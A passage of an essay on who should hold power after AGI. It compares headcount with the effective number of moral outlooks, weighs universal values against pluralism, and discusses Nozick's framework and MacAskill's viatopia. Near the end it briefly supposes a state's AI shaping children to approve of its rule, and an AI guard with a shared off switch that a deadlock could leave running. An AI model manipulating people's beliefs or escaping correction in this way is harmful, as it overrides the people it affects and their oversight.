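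A headcount also counts a million people who agree as a million different outlooks. An alternative is to calculate the effective number of outlooks by squaring each outlook's share of the population, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. If three outlooks have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%, the effective number is 1/(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 2.2, whatever the size of the population.

Suppose a coalition of democracies has those shares, and the whole world has four outlooks with shares of 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%. The world's effective number of outlooks is then about 3.5.

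| Who has power | People represented | Effective number of outlooks |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 1 |
| Coalition of democracies | 760 million | 2.2 |
| All humanity | about 8 billion | 3.5 |

The shares are invented, but they show how the two measures can diverge. Nearly all the gain comes from replacing the single ruler if we measure by headcount, but including the rest of humanity adds about as much as that first step if we measure by outlook. Other shares would give other results, and the formula doesn't measure how deeply the outlooks differ.

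Forethought's argument works better if the right moral view is very rare but evenly spread across the world's population. If one person in a million holds it, a single ruler almost certainly doesn't, while a group of 100 million people should include about 100 who do. Adding billions more people would make little difference to whether anyone holds the view. But moral views cluster by family, religion and language. If an important insight survives only among monks in Bhutan, a group of Americans would lack it however large the group was.

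A view can be represented without anyone acting on it. A minority of 10% can lose every vote, and a majority can ban whatever the minority most values. Most of those affected couldn't vote anyway, because they are animals, people not yet born or perhaps digital minds. Forethought uses this to argue that moving from a democratic coalition to global democracy gains less than it seems. It also means that no electorate, however large, is certain to protect those who can't vote.

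### The case for universal values

A universalist would say that this attention to diversity gives too much weight to bad views. Slavery is wrong in every culture, and an enslaved person doesn't benefit from a wider range of opinions about it. Pettit and Ypi would agree, since they argue that nobody anywhere should live under a master or on unequal terms. Someone can therefore reject rule by one state without believing that morality is relative.

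Outside pressure has ended grave wrongs. Over about 60 years the Royal Navy freed some 150,000 Africans from slave ships. The American government pressed the Mormon Church to give up polygamy, and in 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. After the Second World War, Beate Sirota, an American on the occupation staff, drafted the article of Japan's constitution that gives husbands and wives equal rights. Japan kept the article after regaining its independence in 1952.

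Universalists can also point out that a liberal order leaves more room for other ways of life than most of its rivals. The traditionalist in Lahore could pray, fast and raise a large family under American law, while the liberal from Montevideo could not live as she wished under the laws he favours. If one country's rules had to apply everywhere, that would be a strong reason to prefer liberal rules, even for non-liberals who can't be sure their own side would win.

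Even a liberal world government would have to favour some communities over others. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents withdraw their children from school after the eighth grade. Longer schooling might give those children more choices as adults, but it might also end the Amish way of life within a few generations. A world government would have to decide such cases for thousands of communities.

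The historical examples support pressure against particular wrongs more than they support permanent rule. Japan could have repealed its article after the Americans left. In Lagos, Britain bombarded the town in 1851 and removed its king, partly to stop the slave trade. The trade ended, but Britain annexed Lagos ten years later and ruled people who had no vote in London until Nigeria became independent in 1960.

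Later approval is also weaker evidence that a state's rule was good than it seems. The Mormons came to share the view that outsiders had pressed on them, and people often adopt a belief after they have had to act on it. A state whose AI taught the world's children could probably make most of them approve of its rule, whether or not the rule was good. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people today have the same difficulty judging their own history, since modern values have shaped the people who now call them progress. They suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first.

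The Chinese government could also argue that its values are good for everyone, because people everywhere need food, safety and order before they need elections, and its record in reducing poverty proves it can provide them. An American who finds that argument insufficient should expect a Chinese reader to find the American version equally unconvincing.

### A framework for many utopias

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick proposed a way to avoid choosing a single set of values. He listed people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and doubted that any one kind of society would be best for them all. His alternative was a framework in which people could found whatever communities they liked, and anyone could leave. A community could be strictly religious or hold all property in common, as long as it didn't impose its way of life on the others.

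In such a world, traditionalists could live under religious courts and liberals in cities without them. A community that banned meat might show its neighbours that they could live well without it. Today a woman who wants to leave a strict community may have the right to go but no money and nowhere to live. AGI could make leaving more practical by translating any language and creating the wealth to pay for a new home.

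The framework wouldn't satisfy everyone equally. A Confucian might object that it treats a family like a club that members can quit. Children can't leave by themselves, and Nozick accepted that they would need to know about the alternatives before they could choose. Someone would have to make sure that each community's schools taught children about those alternatives. Farm animals can't leave at all, so an outside authority would have to protect them or accept whatever each community did to them.

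MacAskill has a related idea called viatopia. People would aim for a state of affairs from which they could steer towards a good society, rather than choosing its final form at the outset. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* compares this to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, which agreed on a process that left room for experiment. The Convention also shows how a process can fail people who have no part in designing it. The delegates barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it took a civil war to abolish slavery.

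Either plan would need a guard to keep the peace between communities and to stop any of them from trapping its members. The guard would also have to stop communities from building a hostile superintelligence, which would probably mean inspecting data centres everywhere. A guard strong enough to do that could also take over the communities. If the guard were one superpower, everyone else's freedom would again depend on its goodwill.

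An AI guard with a short list of duties might be safer than a government with general powers. Its orders could be only to stop invasions and dangerous AI projects and to keep every border open to people who wanted to leave. Several peoples could hold copies of its weights and share control of the off switch, and changing its orders could require broad agreement among those who lived under them. But these peoples might disagree about whether a strict school was educating children or trapping them, and the guard would have to act on somebody's interpretation. A deadlock over the off switch could also leave a bad guard running.

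The ruling state would have to give up its control while it was still strong enough to refuse. A well-meaning government would have a reason to give it up, because it couldn't be sure that its values were right or that its successors would be as kind.
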